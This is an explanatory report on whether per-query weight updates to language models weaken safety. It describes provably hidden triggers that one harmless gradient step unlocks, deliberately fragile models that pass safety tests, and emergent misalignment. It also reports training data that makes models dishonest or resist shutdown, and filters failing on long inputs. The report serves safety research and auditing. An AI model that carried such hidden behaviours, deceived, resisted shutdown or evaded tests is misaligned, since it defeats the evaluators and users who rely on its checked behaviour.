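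For any pair of weights whose product is 1, the output for x = 1 after the step is 1 + 0.01(w₁² + w₂²) + 0.0001. Equal weights make this as small as possible, so no model of this kind changes less than A. The change has no upper limit. With weights of 100 and 0.01, the output would jump from 1 to about 101.

### From two weights to a network

In a real network the weights form matrices. Bakman and colleagues take the final layer of an aligned network, write it as a product of two matrices W₂W₁, and insert an invertible matrix A and its inverse between them:

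W₂W₁ = (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁)

A and A⁻¹ cancel, so every output stays the same, but the gradients change. In the two-weight model, A is the single number 0.1 and can only make learning faster. With two or more hidden units, it can also change what the network learns. Bakman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any update set and any forbidden pair, some choice of A makes the network give the forbidden output after one step. One condition is that the network makes some error on the update set, since otherwise the gradient is zero and the weights don't change.

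Like Liu's two agents, the aligned network and its rewritten version produce transcripts that no tester can tell apart. Even someone who asked every possible question would have to pass both networks or fail both, and so would be wrong about one of them. This limit is stricter than the one that rare situations create. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses models that misbehave only in contexts that testers seldom sample, and a tester who has asked too few questions of such a model can often ask more. More questions don't help with the rewritten network, because it gives no bad answers until somebody updates it.

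The proof covers only the squared-error loss and updates to the last two layers, although Bakman and colleagues say it extends to other losses. More importantly for test-time training, A depends on the update set and the step size. For each update there is a twin that fails after it, but the proof doesn't produce a single twin that fails after every update. For example, a network rewritten to fail on the tenant's lease might not fail on someone else's.

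In a short version of *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a second theorem shows that a network can hide up to h − 1 forbidden pairs that a single update reveals, where h is the number of hidden units in the rewritten layer. To check this on a language model, Bakman and colleagues measured how many random strings Llama-3.2-3B could give a probability of at most 10% before an update and at least 90% after. The number rose roughly in proportion to the width of the LoRA adapter, which they varied from 2 to 16. They conclude that larger models can hide more, but they varied only the adapter on one model with 3 billion weights. Their experiment doesn't show whether a model with 300 billion weights could hide a hundred times as much.

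### One step on 32 harmless examples

For the main experiment, Bakman and colleagues compared ordinary versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B with versions that they had deliberately built to be fragile. Each model took one gradient step, with a step size of 0.0001, on 32 examples from Alpaca. The researchers then repeated the test with other harmless data: different Alpaca examples, a similar collection of instructions called Dolly, and school mathematics problems. This table gives the share of answers to AdvBench's harmful requests that a judge rated safe, in per cent:

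| Model | Before | Same Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Llama, fragile | 95.4 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Mistral, ordinary | 85.2 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral, fragile | 94.8 | 4.4 | 23.2 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral scored almost ten points better on safety than the ordinary one, so anyone choosing between them by those scores would have picked the wrong model.

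Behaviours other than refusal also changed. A fragile Llama built to become dishonest answered 55% of trivia questions correctly before the step and 6% after it, while the ordinary one went from 59% to 58%. In a privacy test, the models were supposed to have forgotten facts about invented authors. The fragile versions revealed none of those facts before the step and all of them after it, but they answered questions on real authors and general knowledge about as well as before. A provider who checked only the quality of the answers could easily have missed the change.

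The effect largely carried over to data like Alpaca and mostly disappeared with mathematics, but whether it disappears depends on the step size. Bakman and colleagues also built a fragile Llama for a step ten times larger. One such step on the mathematics problems raised the model's average harm rating on AdvBench from 1.03 to 4.85, as scored by a second judge on a scale from 1 to 5.

The attempt failed with a step ten times smaller than in the main experiment. The resulting Llama already gave unsafe answers to nearly half of the AdvBench requests before any update, so a plain test would have exposed it. Small steps may be hard to exploit because they require larger weights. In the two-weight model, model B would need a first weight of about 32 instead of 10 to double its output with a step of 0.001. A provider who takes very small steps reduces the risk that an update will make a well-behaved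 model unsafe, but probably also limits useful learning.

Further harmless training didn't repair the damage. The fragile Llama was still safe on only 18.5% of requests after 200 steps on the original Alpaca examples, and on 31.7% after 200 steps on other Alpaca examples.

Unlike the networks in the proof, these fragile models answer slightly differently from the ordinary ones before the update, so a thorough enough test might in principle tell them apart. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever builds such a model can prepare it for any fixed benchmark.

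### The ordinary versions

The ordinary Llama's score on AdvBench changed by about a point at most, and its scores on two other lists of harmful requests changed by less than half a point. It also kept refusing at the larger and smaller step sizes.

Bakman and colleagues also call the ordinary Mistral stable, which slightly overstates the result. Its share of safe answers fell by at most 2.6 percentage points on the other two lists, but on AdvBench it fell by more than six after a step on Dolly or on mathematics, or about 33 more unsafe answers per 500 requests. The second judge also found its AdvBench answers slightly more harmful. At a step size ten times larger, the ordinary Mistral broke down altogether. So one step on harmless data does little to these two models if the step is small enough, and how small it must be differs between models.

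Bakman and colleagues don't claim that normal training produces models that a single gradient step can misalign. A forum post about the work, *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, describes the theorems as existence results and the natural occurrence of such models as "not likely".

Springer and colleagues calculate what would happen if a harmless update pointed in a random direction. If refusals depend on d directions in the space of a model's n weights, only about d/n of the update's squared length would fall on them. With 1,000 sensitive directions in a model of 3 billion weights, that is one part in three million. Springer and colleagues don't expect real training to stay random for long, but in their theory the damage to refusals builds up over many steps rather than appearing at the first.

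The weights of a real language model can be rewritten without changing its outputs. For example, an attention layer multiplies its query and key projection matrices together, so scaling one up and the other down by the same factor cancels out. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled small text classifiers this way and measured the first-order effect of one gradient step on the product of the two matrices. Across 66 comparisons, the rescaling made that effect 10 to 23 times larger.

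Public models look much less lopsided than model B. Kim checked eight and could balance each pair of matrices by multiplying one by a factor between 0.837 and 1.077 and dividing the other by the same factor. Model B would need a factor of 10. If the two-weight model were as lopsided as the most lopsided pair Kim found, it would output 1.0214 after its step, compared with 1.0201 for model A. But Kim checked only text classifiers and an image model, and a model with balanced matrices could still have been rewritten in the more elaborate ways used in the proof.

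Ordinary engineering can also change the balance between neighbouring matrices. Kim points out that some standard compression methods rescale them on purpose, because this makes the model easier to store with fewer bits. The rescaling leaves the model's answers the same. A host that prepared a model this way and then switched on per-query updates could get stronger or weaker updates than the developer saw at the same learning rate. Nobody seems to have measured whether this affects refusals.

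### What a possibility proof is worth

Suppose a tester thinks that one in a thousand models like the one under test hides a trigger, and that the rest are identical except that they lack one. Both kinds are equally likely to pass every test, so however many tests the model passes, the chance that it hides a trigger is still one in a thousand. Passing does rule out models that misbehave openly, but confidence that there is no trigger has to come from other evidence, such as who trained the model and how, or what happened when people updated similar models.

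The origin of the weights therefore matters. A company that trains and updates its own model has little reason to sabotage it, but a service that lets customers update open models from many sources has less assurance that the weights are safe. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious publisher can release a small model that passes safety tests but misbehaves after users fine-tune it on their own harmless data.

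The same study also tested models that had not been sabotaged. Llama-3.2-3B, which barely changed after one step in the other study, gave harmful answers to 4.4% of requests at the start. After 2,000 steps on harmless data, the rate was between 11.0% and 42.7%, depending on whether the data were general instructions, medical questions, mathematics or code. For the 1-billion-weight version, two of the four datasets made the model safer and two made it less safe, and a user could not have predicted which from its starting score of 13.9%.

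The effects of fine-tuning also vary across larger collections of models. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B with the original models. Alignment scores often shifted, but the direction and size of the shifts differed between models and between categories of behaviour, so the paper recommends evaluating each fine-tuned model separately.

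A model's safety after an update can depend more on the training data than on the starting model. Wang and colleagues' models stayed safe after training on ordinary Alpaca data. The researchers also reworded 100 of the Alpaca questions so that Llama-3.1-8B was more inclined to refuse them, and kept the harmless answers. After 250 steps of training, the model's harm score, where 1 is harmless, was 1.07 with wording it refused 6% of the time and 2.03 with wording it refused 88% of the time. This effect is gradual and has an understandable cause, unlike a hidden trigger.

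So the theorem proves less about unsabotaged models than its title suggests, and the measured erosion described in earlier sections is the more practical concern. Even without a hidden trigger, a good score before an update often predicts the score afterwards poorly.

### What access to the weights adds

The theorem applies to testers who see only the stored model's answers. A tester who can read model B's weights and knows the update rule can calculate that the output will jump to 2.00. More simply, anyone who can run the update, or query a live system with updating switched on, can test the adapted model directly, though each test covers only one update.

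Gradients offer a shortcut. Let L_V be the loss on the update data, and let L_O be the loss on forbidden answers, which is low when the model is likely to give them. For a small step of size η,

L_O(θ′) ≈ L_O(θ) − η ∇L_O · ∇L_V

The effect of an update on forbidden answers can be predicted from two gradients, one for the forbidden answers, computed in advance, and one for the update, which the server computes anyway. If they point in similar directions, the update makes forbidden answers more likely. The same calculation for model B predicts an output of 2.0001, and the true value is 2.0002.

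The approximation holds only for small steps. If Springer and colleagues are right that the training path bends towards the sensitive directions, a check at the starting weights would miss damage that appears after several steps. The check also depends on having the right forbidden answers. *Follow the Gradient* used gradients to help trace broad misbehaviour back to the narrow training data that had caused it. In two separately fine-tuned model families, the harmful training examples had gradients closer on average to those of the misbehaviour than similar-looking harmless examples did. The method compared the training data with harmful answers that the finished model had already given, so it is better suited to explaining a failure than to forecasting one.

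Auditors should also be careful about treating a large gradient as a sign that a part of the network is important, as people often do. When Kim rescaled models without changing their answers, the gradient-based lists of the three most important attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) typically shared only one member before and after. Ranking heads by how the answers changed when they were switched off gave the same list every time. A raw gradient is the right tool for predicting what a given update will do to given weights, but a poor one for locating a safety behaviour in the network. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, harmless training made refusals especially sensitive to changes in the MLP blocks of the late layers, so those blocks are one place to look.

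To check for planted behaviour with less compute, Gloaguen and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the stored weights, or quantising them, and then testing the model. This worked on models with up to 3 billion weights. But a gradient step is far from random, so a model that behaves well with added noise might still behave badly after such a step.

Reading a model's weights is of little use for predicting its behaviour after an update without knowing the update rule. *Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) reports that two networks that compute the same function can compute very different ones "after only a single update". It proposes a rule that divides each weight's step by a factor built from the other weights on the same paths through the network. Under this rule, w₁ in the two-weight model grows by 0.01/w₂ and w₂ by 0.01/w₁. Model A again becomes (1.01, 1.01) and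 model B becomes (10.1, 0.101), so both output 1.0201.

The gap between the two models disappears under that rule, and a provider can choose which update rule it uses. But Path-SGD cancels only the rescaling of individual units, and the matrix A in the proof can also mix units, so Path-SGD wouldn't remove the problem in general. Neyshabur and colleagues also tested it only on small image classifiers.

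The forum post also raises the possibility of relying on filters outside the model, which updates to the model don't change, instead of expecting the model itself to stay aligned. A reader doubted that such guardrails would keep working as AI improves. The reply conceded that more capable models can fool guardrails more easily, but argued that guardrails are still quite powerful for now.

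## Is changing the weights riskier than changing the prompt?

The tenant's server could have put the lease in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged, as most chatbots do today. Text in a prompt can weaken refusals too, so weight updates add risk only if they do more damage than the same text would in the prompt.

Let m be the material, such as a lease or a few worked examples, and let q be a harmful request that follows it. A system can handle them in three ways:

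1. Context only: the base model θ reads m and q.
2. Update only: the server computes θ′ = T(θ, m; λ), and the adapted model reads q alone.
3. Both: the adapted model reads m and q.

A server that trains on the whole prompt, like the tenant's, works in the third way, so its update adds to any effect the text has in context. The prompt-only experiment measured this added effect when m was the harmful request itself, and one step roughly tripled the average any-of-ten rate.

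Comparing context only with update only is harder to do fairly. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, set three conditions: the task must be precisely defined, both routes must use the same data and their own best settings, and the measure must mean the same thing for both. They argue that earlier studies got contradictory results because they broke one or more of these conditions.

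### The same five examples by both routes

The closest thing to a matched safety comparison is in an appendix to the study by Antonelli and colleagues. They showed the base model five examples designed to weaken refusals as earlier turns of the conversation, then sent a harmful request. Separately, they trained a LoRA adapter on the same five examples and sent the harmful request without them. Across seven open models, the any-of-ten rate averaged 10.9% with the examples in context and 94.9% after five training steps.

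With the examples in context, five of the seven models refused every harmful request. The other two, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, accounted for all of the rise above the 4.0% measured without examples. Gemma 7B was also the only model in which a single training step did less damage than putting the examples in context (24% against 42%). After a second step, training did more damage.

The comparison uses the same data and the same judge for both routes, but it doesn't give each route its best settings. The researchers tuned the weight updates to do damage but tried only one in-context arrangement, with five examples. Long prompts can hold hundreds of examples, so a stronger in-context version would probably narrow the gap. The examples were also harmful by design, so the comparison is poor evidence about a lease.

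The gap probably exists because a model's ability to refuse is still intact when harmful examples appear in its prompt, so it can detect them and respond more cautiously. A gradient step on the same examples makes them more probable whatever they contain, and the model cannot refuse the update.

### What safety training and filters miss

Safety training rewards a model for responding well to many kinds of prompts, including hostile ones, so a hostile prompt in use is a new example of something the model has practised. But safety training doesn't usually reward the model for still refusing after a gradient step on a document from an unknown source. This is the main theoretical reason to expect weight updates to be riskier than prompts, and it would no longer hold if developers included such updates in safety training.

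Providers also screen text with filters, but filtering the adaptation data doesn't directly check what the model learned from it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 6,575 training sets that look fairly ordinary but give a model one of eight unwanted behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. In 63% of trials on 64 of these sets, machine-learning researchers correctly picked out a behaviour that the data would cause, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier model did so in 86%. Filtering would be harder in real use, because the behaviours to consider wouldn't be specified in advance.

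Ye and colleagues searched for such datasets deliberately, so the size of their collection doesn't show how often ordinary text has side effects. But they also cite an accidental case, Anthropic's finding that a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Their own datasets have about 150 examples each, far more than a per-query update would use, and some may well have no effect on a model that trains for two steps.

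Subliminal learning is an extreme case of the same problem. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment, in which researchers tell one model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes develops a preference for cats too. Filtering the training data for mentions of cats wouldn't prevent this, because the numbers contain none. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, which is also the usual form of a per-query adapter. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found that its strength depends on the trait, the task and the model, and that one model family, Ministral, didn't show it at all. A provider that trains models on their own answers, or on another model's, has more reason to worry about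 this than one that trains on leases.

Text in a prompt is also easier to remove than a learned change that a provider has kept. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied models that had learned to misbehave broadly from narrow training data, and found that editing their weights afterwards did not remove the behaviour.

### Long prompts also wear refusals down

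However, context can also make a frozen model unsafe. In 2024, research on many-shot prompting found that filling a prompt with many harmful exchanges could overcome a model's refusals. Later work has found similar effects in more varied settings.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed conversations in which a simulated user kept pressing a model for harmful answers. The model was almost always safe in the opening turns, but its safety began to fall at a depth of three or four and was roughly 45% by depth 11. After depths of 30 to 40, the simulated user's messages were often harmless again, but the model's safety didn't recover to match. The study suggests that the model's earlier concessions, which were still in the context, influenced its later answers, though it doesn't treat accumulated context as the only cause.

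A model that has given in once carries a record of it into the next answer. This resembles a persistent update, but the record disappears when the user opens a new conversation.

*When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents with padded contexts and found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably, and not always in the same direction. Some models refused much more after a certain amount of padding, perhaps for reasons that had little to do with safety. Performance also dropped sharply by the time contexts reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models that accept more than a million. If a model refuses because it has lost track of the task, it looks safe on a refusal test even though it is useless to the user.

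Length also weakens the filters that are supposed to give text its advantage. *LongGuard* (2026) found that as inputs grew from about 250 tokens to 32,000, the share of unsafe content that safety filters caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, while their treatment of safe content barely changed. Most of the loss came from dilution. When the extra length was harmless filler, the catch rate fell from 76% to 25%. When the unsafe content was repeated to keep pace with the length, the filters caught 42 points more of it at 32,000 tokens. A single dangerous passage in a forty-page document is therefore hard to catch. Updating the weights on that document doesn't avoid the problem, because a filter that screens the adaptation data has to read the same forty pages.

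Context compression is a middle case between changing the prompt and changing the weights. An encoder replaces a long text with a much shorter set of vectors, which the model reads instead. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026), one version of Mistral refused 62.8% of harmful prompts as plain text and 10.9% after compression. With a newer version and a different compressor, the refusal rate fell from 20.5% to 9.0%, and on AdvBench from 42.9% to 31.5%. The models still refused almost none of the safe prompts. A system can therefore lose most of its refusals with every weight fixed, because compression gives the model inputs unlike those in its safety training.

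### Bad habits picked up from a prompt

Researchers first noticed emergent misalignment in fine-tuning. After training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, a model begins to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Examples in a prompt can also cause this, which makes it a weaker argument against weight updates.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of eight bad answers about risky investments or extreme sports, with the same answers framed either as demonstrations of how the assistant replies or as documents to consult. They then asked 64 questions, mostly on other subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time with the documents and about 30 percentage points more often with the demonstrations. On the 35 questions furthest from money and danger, the investment examples led to misaligned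 answers 28.6% of the time as demonstrations and 1.1% as documents.

The effect depends heavily on the model. It was smaller in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. Several smaller open models mostly refused to follow the bad examples or became incoherent, even with 128 examples. In Gemini, the investment examples had the strongest effect when there were two to eight of them, and the effect faded in longer contexts as the model began to refuse. This differs from the usual pattern in long prompts, where more examples do more harm.

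Context had one clear advantage in this study. A system message telling Gemini to treat the material as untrusted evidence cut the rate of misaligned answers from between 40% and 56% to zero in all four tests, with 105 answers in each. Liu and colleagues didn't test this instruction against material optimised to get round it.

Labels work much less reliably in training than in a prompt. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes negation neglect, in which a model fine-tuned on documents plainly marked as fictional treats their main claims as true anyway. The paper proposes a separate, pretrained module that edits the gradients so that the model learns the text as labeled. If a tenant uploads a landlord's letter marked "this is false", a model may answer correctly with the letter and note in its prompt, but wrongly if its weights are updated on them for that query.

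Framing can still help in training. In the experiments that first identified emergent misalignment, presenting the same insecure code as material for a security course removed most of the broad misbehaviour. So a label can change what a model infers about an example's purpose, though it does less to stop the model from absorbing a stated fact. A provider couldn't assume that either effect would carry over to an update of a few steps.

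Changing the weights and changing the prompt may act through the same internal mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that existed before any fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during training cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of answers. This suggests that training makes an existing tendency easier to trigger, and that a prompt might trigger it too.

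Even so, the resulting misbehaviour is distributed differently across prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far test prompts lay from the training data in the base model's internal representation, and how malicious the answers were. In models fine-tuned on insecure code, answers got worse as prompts came closer to the training data, with an average correlation between distance and maliciousness of −0.75 across four models. When the same base models instead saw eight malicious answers in the prompt, the correlation averaged +0.43 but varied widely between models. Their answers were also less malicious on average, scoring 17 out of 100 compared with 28 for the fine-tuned models.

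The scores don't show which route is riskier, because one group of models learned from code and the other read malicious answers to general questions. The pattern is still useful. If an update does the most damage on inputs similar to its adaptation data, a per-query update does the most damage on the user's own query, and a test on unrelated prompts would underestimate the harm.

### When reading resembles training

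Some researchers have argued that in-context learning is itself a kind of training. If a model internally performs something like gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, changing the prompt looks less different from changing the weights.

In a simple case the match is exact. Suppose the task is to predict y as w times x, with w starting at 0, and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4). One gradient step on the loss ½Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)² gives

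w = ηΣxᵢyᵢ

With η = 0.1, w becomes 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, so after one step the model predicts 3 for x = 3, halfway to the right answer of 6.

An attention layer can get the same result without ever computing w. It compares the new input with each example and adds up the examples' y values, weighted by how well they match. In a simplified layer that uses plain multiplication for the match, the output for x = 3 is

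0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.1 × 30 = 3

Both calculations multiply the same numbers in a different order, so one pass through this layer is one step of gradient descent.

Unlike this layer, real models convert match scores into proportions, stack dozens of layers with other operations between them, and start with a great deal of knowledge instead of a zero. Liu and colleagues list this idea, which they trace to von Oswald and colleagues (2023), as one of four current explanations of in-context learning.

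Even if the match were perfect, the internal step and a test-time update would differ in a way that matters for safety. The internal step adjusts w, a number that concerns only the task in the prompt, while a test-time update adjusts θ, the weights that also produce the model's refusals. A model could run gradient descent internally on a hundred harmless examples without changing the weights that its safety training shaped.

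Ghosh and colleagues tested how closely learning in context resembles fine-tuning in real models. They invented artificial languages with strict grammars, gave 18 open models up to 1,024 sample strings either in context or through fine-tuning, and checked whether the models preferred grammatical strings to slightly wrong ones. Fine-tuning usually worked better on the language the samples came from, and the two methods did equally well on related languages. The two versions of a model agreed fairly well on which strings were probable while both had learned the language only partly, but diverged as they got better at it.

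A per-query update of one or two steps usually leaves the material only partly learned, so it may fall in the range where reading and training have similar effects. That would fit the finding that one step often did little harm while five did a lot. But Ghosh and colleagues studied grammar and didn't test safety, so their result may not apply to refusal.

Models often use new facts better when given them in the prompt than when trained on them. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its context or as training data. After training on descriptions of fictional celebrities in one order, the model scored close to zero on questions that reversed the order. With the whole dataset in context, it was almost always right. The gap was smaller for a larger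 body of connected facts, and training worked much better when the researchers also trained on inferences that a model had written out from the facts.

Which route is riskier depends partly on the harm. If the danger is that a document teaches a model something it shouldn't help with, such as a technical procedure that developers had filtered out of its training text, a frozen model with the document in its prompt may use that information better than a model updated on the document. If the danger is that the model stops refusing, the matched evidence suggests that updating the weights is riskier. A system that updates the weights and also keeps the document in the prompt, like the tenant's, could have both risks.

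### Weights or memory?

Imagine a version of In-Place TTT, the fast-weight design, that updates its matrix after every token instead of after every chunk. If W is the matrix that the developer shipped and S is everything added since, the layer computes (W + S)z for each new vector z and then updates

S ← S + ηvzᵀ

where v is the target for that token. An engineer could describe this as a model whose weights change with every token. Another engineer could say that the weights W never change, and that S is a state that the network carries forward as it reads. Networks of that kind, called recurrent networks, have existed for decades, and nobody describes them as being retrained on each sentence.

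The same computation can be described as changing the model's weights or as updating its hidden state, so the model gives the same answers and does the same harm under either description. The literature uses both. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, which Antonelli and colleagues cite for training on the prompt, calls its models "RNNs with expressive hidden states" in its subtitle.

Ordinary attention is ambiguous in the same way. The w in the previous example changes with each pair in the prompt, and a layer that stored w would have a fast weight. The usual layer instead stores the pairs and recomputes the answer each time. An operator could even call a LoRA adapter a state, since the server keeps it separate from the frozen model and discards it at the end.

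Developers could therefore get around a rule that treated "weight changes" as dangerous and "memory" as safe by calling their weight changes memory. The rule would also group a fast-weight layer, which its developer trained to update well, with an improvised gradient step on a model that had never been updated during use, even though the two differ in ways that matter.

### Five properties that matter more than the name

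The risk depends first on which weights can change, as well as how much they change. A change to the weights used for refusals can weaken refusals directly, while a prompt can only influence how the model uses those weights. In-Place TTT updates MLP blocks, and Guo and colleagues found refusals especially sensitive to changes in the late ones. A fast-weight layer there could therefore affect refusals even though it changes little else.

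Safety training may or may not include the weight updates made for each query. A model trained to refuse while its weights change is better prepared than one trained only with fixed weights. Similarly, safety training may or may not include long or compressed prompts. If it left out compressed prompts, that would help explain why compression does so much damage.

Lifetime determines how many answers a bad change can reach, as the arithmetic of temporary and persistent updates showed.

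Text is much easier to read than weights, but the gap may be narrower than it looks. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that comparing a model's internal activity before and after narrow training can reveal what the training was about. Conversely, the datasets that Ye and colleagues collected are readable, yet experts mostly failed to predict their effects.

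The last property is who chooses the data. The tenant chose to upload the lease, but the landlord wrote it, and a stranger may have written a retrieved web page. Prompts carry this risk too, but an update lets a stranger's text change the weights, where its effect is harder to override with a system message.

The table applies the five properties to a long prompt, a notes file that an agent keeps between tasks, a fast-weight layer and a LoRA adapter trained for one query.

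| | Long prompt | Notes file | Fast-weight layer | Per-query adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters that can move | None | None | Chosen matrices | Whatever the adapter attaches to |
| Update in the safety-training loop | Yes, for prompts like those in training | Sometimes | Possible | Ordinarily no |
| Lifetime | One conversation | Until someone deletes it | Usually one document or conversation | One answer |
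| Legibility | Readable | Readable | Mostly opaque | Mostly opaque |
| Who chooses the data | User and authors of documents | The agent, from its experience | User and authors of documents | User and authors, with the provider choosing what to train on |

The long prompt is the safest option overall, but conversations and agent tasks can now be long enough for refusals to weaken well before the context window is full. Starting a new conversation removes the problem, although an agent in the middle of a long task may not be able to start one.

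The notes file changes no weights and people can read it, but in the experiment by Shao and colleagues, notes about ordinary programming badly weakened a coding agent's refusals. Notes are also the easiest of the four to copy. One agent can pass a bad habit to another by sharing a file, even if the two run on different models, whereas an adapter works only with the base model it was made for. A notes file shared across a company may deserve more attention than an adapter that exists for ten seconds.

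The risk of the fast-weight layer depends almost entirely on the second row. Its developer already trains it with the updating switched on, so running safety training the same way would take little extra engineering, and would make the layer's risk much closer to that of the long prompt than to that of the adapter. If safety training ran with the updating off, the refusals would have been learned by a version of the model that users never interact with. Published results for such layers mostly concern accuracy and speed, so a buyer would have to ask the developer how safety training was done.

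The per-query adapter has the worst combination in the first two rows but the best lifetime. Its risk also depends more than the others' on settings the provider controls. One training step did much less harm than five in the matched comparison, and training on harmless material may do little harm. If the provider keeps the adapter for a month or uses it for all users, the adapter loses its one advantage and its other entries in the table stay the same.

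## Auditing adapters that exist for seconds

Suppose a tenant changes the locks on an AI assistant's advice, loses in court, and complains to the provider three weeks later. The server discarded the adapter as soon as it finished the answer. The adapter is auditable if the provider can still determine which weights produced the answer, why they had those values, and whether the same fault affected anyone else.

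Barez, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that harm from a model that learns in use could come from its original training, its later learning or both, which makes incidents harder to attribute. In the tenant's case, the provider could separate these causes fairly easily if it still had both sets of weights. It could give θ and θ′ the lease and the question a few hundred times each and count how often each gave bad advice. If the base model gave bad advice just as often, the update wasn't the cause.

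### Keeping the adapter or keeping the recipe

The provider can keep either the adapter itself or what it needs to recreate it: the base model's version, the adaptation data, the settings, the random seed and the code version.

Storing every adapter would take a lot of space. If a model has 128 weight matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of width 16 adds 131,072 numbers to each, or about 16.8 million in total. At 16 bits per number, that is 34 MB. A million queries a day would produce 34 TB of adapters a day, or about 12,000 TB a year. The recipe for rebuilding an adapter takes a few kilobytes for a short question and about 100 kilobytes for one that includes a forty-page lease.

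| | Stored adapter | Stored recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Space for a million queries | 34 TB | Under 100 GB, even with a lease every time |
| Finding which weights produced the answer | Load the file | Replay the update |
| Finding why they had those values | Hard without the data | Rerun with parts of the data removed or other settings |
| Finding who else was affected | Needs a log linking answers to adapters | Needs the same log |
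| After a change of hardware or software | Works while the provider keeps the base model | May not replay exactly |

The log of links matters most when a provider caches and reuses adapters. It should also record which request each update belongs to, as the serving system RW-TTT does.

A recipe for rebuilding an adapter can easily omit something that affects the weights. Antonelli and colleagues, for example, used dropout to ignore a random 5% of the adapter's inputs during training. A replay without dropout would produce different weights, as would one with the wrong learning rate or adapter width. Methods that train on the model's own answers need those answers in the recipe too, because they may differ on replay. If refusal won a vote by 33 to 31, one changed answer could produce a tie.

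Saved weights alone are also not enough to resume an update partway through. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what else a checkpoint needs: the optimizer's running averages and step count, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the place in the data. A server that resets after every answer does not need to save most of this, because each update starts from the same fresh state. If updates persist, the provider needs regular checkpoints. With one every 100 updates, an investigator who wants the weights after update 437 can restore the checkpoint from update 400 and replay 37 updates instead of all 437.

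The system can also store a hash of each adapter next to its recipe. At 32 bytes each, a million hashes take only 32 MB. An investigator who replays an adapter can confirm the weights are right by comparing hashes, but the hashes will match only if the replay is exact to the last bit.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers round almost every result when they calculate with fractions, so the order of the calculation can change the answer. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds 100.4 to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

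*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, getting the same result every time on one machine, from reproducibility, getting the same result bit for bit on different hardware. Results can differ across hardware because a graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and different designs combine the lanes in different orders. Some chips also round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Using the same random seed isn't enough either, because an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU turn it into three different random sequences.

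Serving many users at once also makes audits harder, because batch size affects which numerical routines the server uses. The rounding in the tenant's update can therefore depend on how many other people were online. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that hosted models vary for this reason even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed produced identical output on replay. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), however, cites studies that challenge the assumption that temperature 0, fixed seeds and single-request batches guarantee identical output.

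The differences are usually tiny. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that 10,000 runs on two machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs all matched to the last bit. Between the H100 and the older A100, the model's raw scores for the next token differed by about 10⁻⁷. A gap that small matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but picking the other one can change the rest of the answer. For the tenant's complaint, a replayed adapter with slightly different rounding would probably be good enough, since the provider wants to know whether the update made bad advice more common. It wouldn't be good enough in a dispute over whether the provider had altered its records, because the hash wouldn't match.

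### Progress on exact replay

Exact replay has become much more practical in 2026. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can replay any step of its training on a single ordinary machine and check the result bit for bit. Their software always adds the numbers in a sum in the same order, which slows it somewhat, and computes each random number directly from the seed and that number's position in the sequence. *CertiSum* (2026) presents a method for training in a 4-bit number format that gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and is often faster than training in the usual 16-bit format.

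Xia and colleagues come closest to the per-query case, because they replay the training of LoRA adapters. They reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Their system is for customers who pay someone else to fine-tune a model and want to check the work. The provider records every step and seals the records with hashes before the auditor picks random steps to replay. Without the seal, a provider could rewrite its records once it knew which steps the auditor would check.

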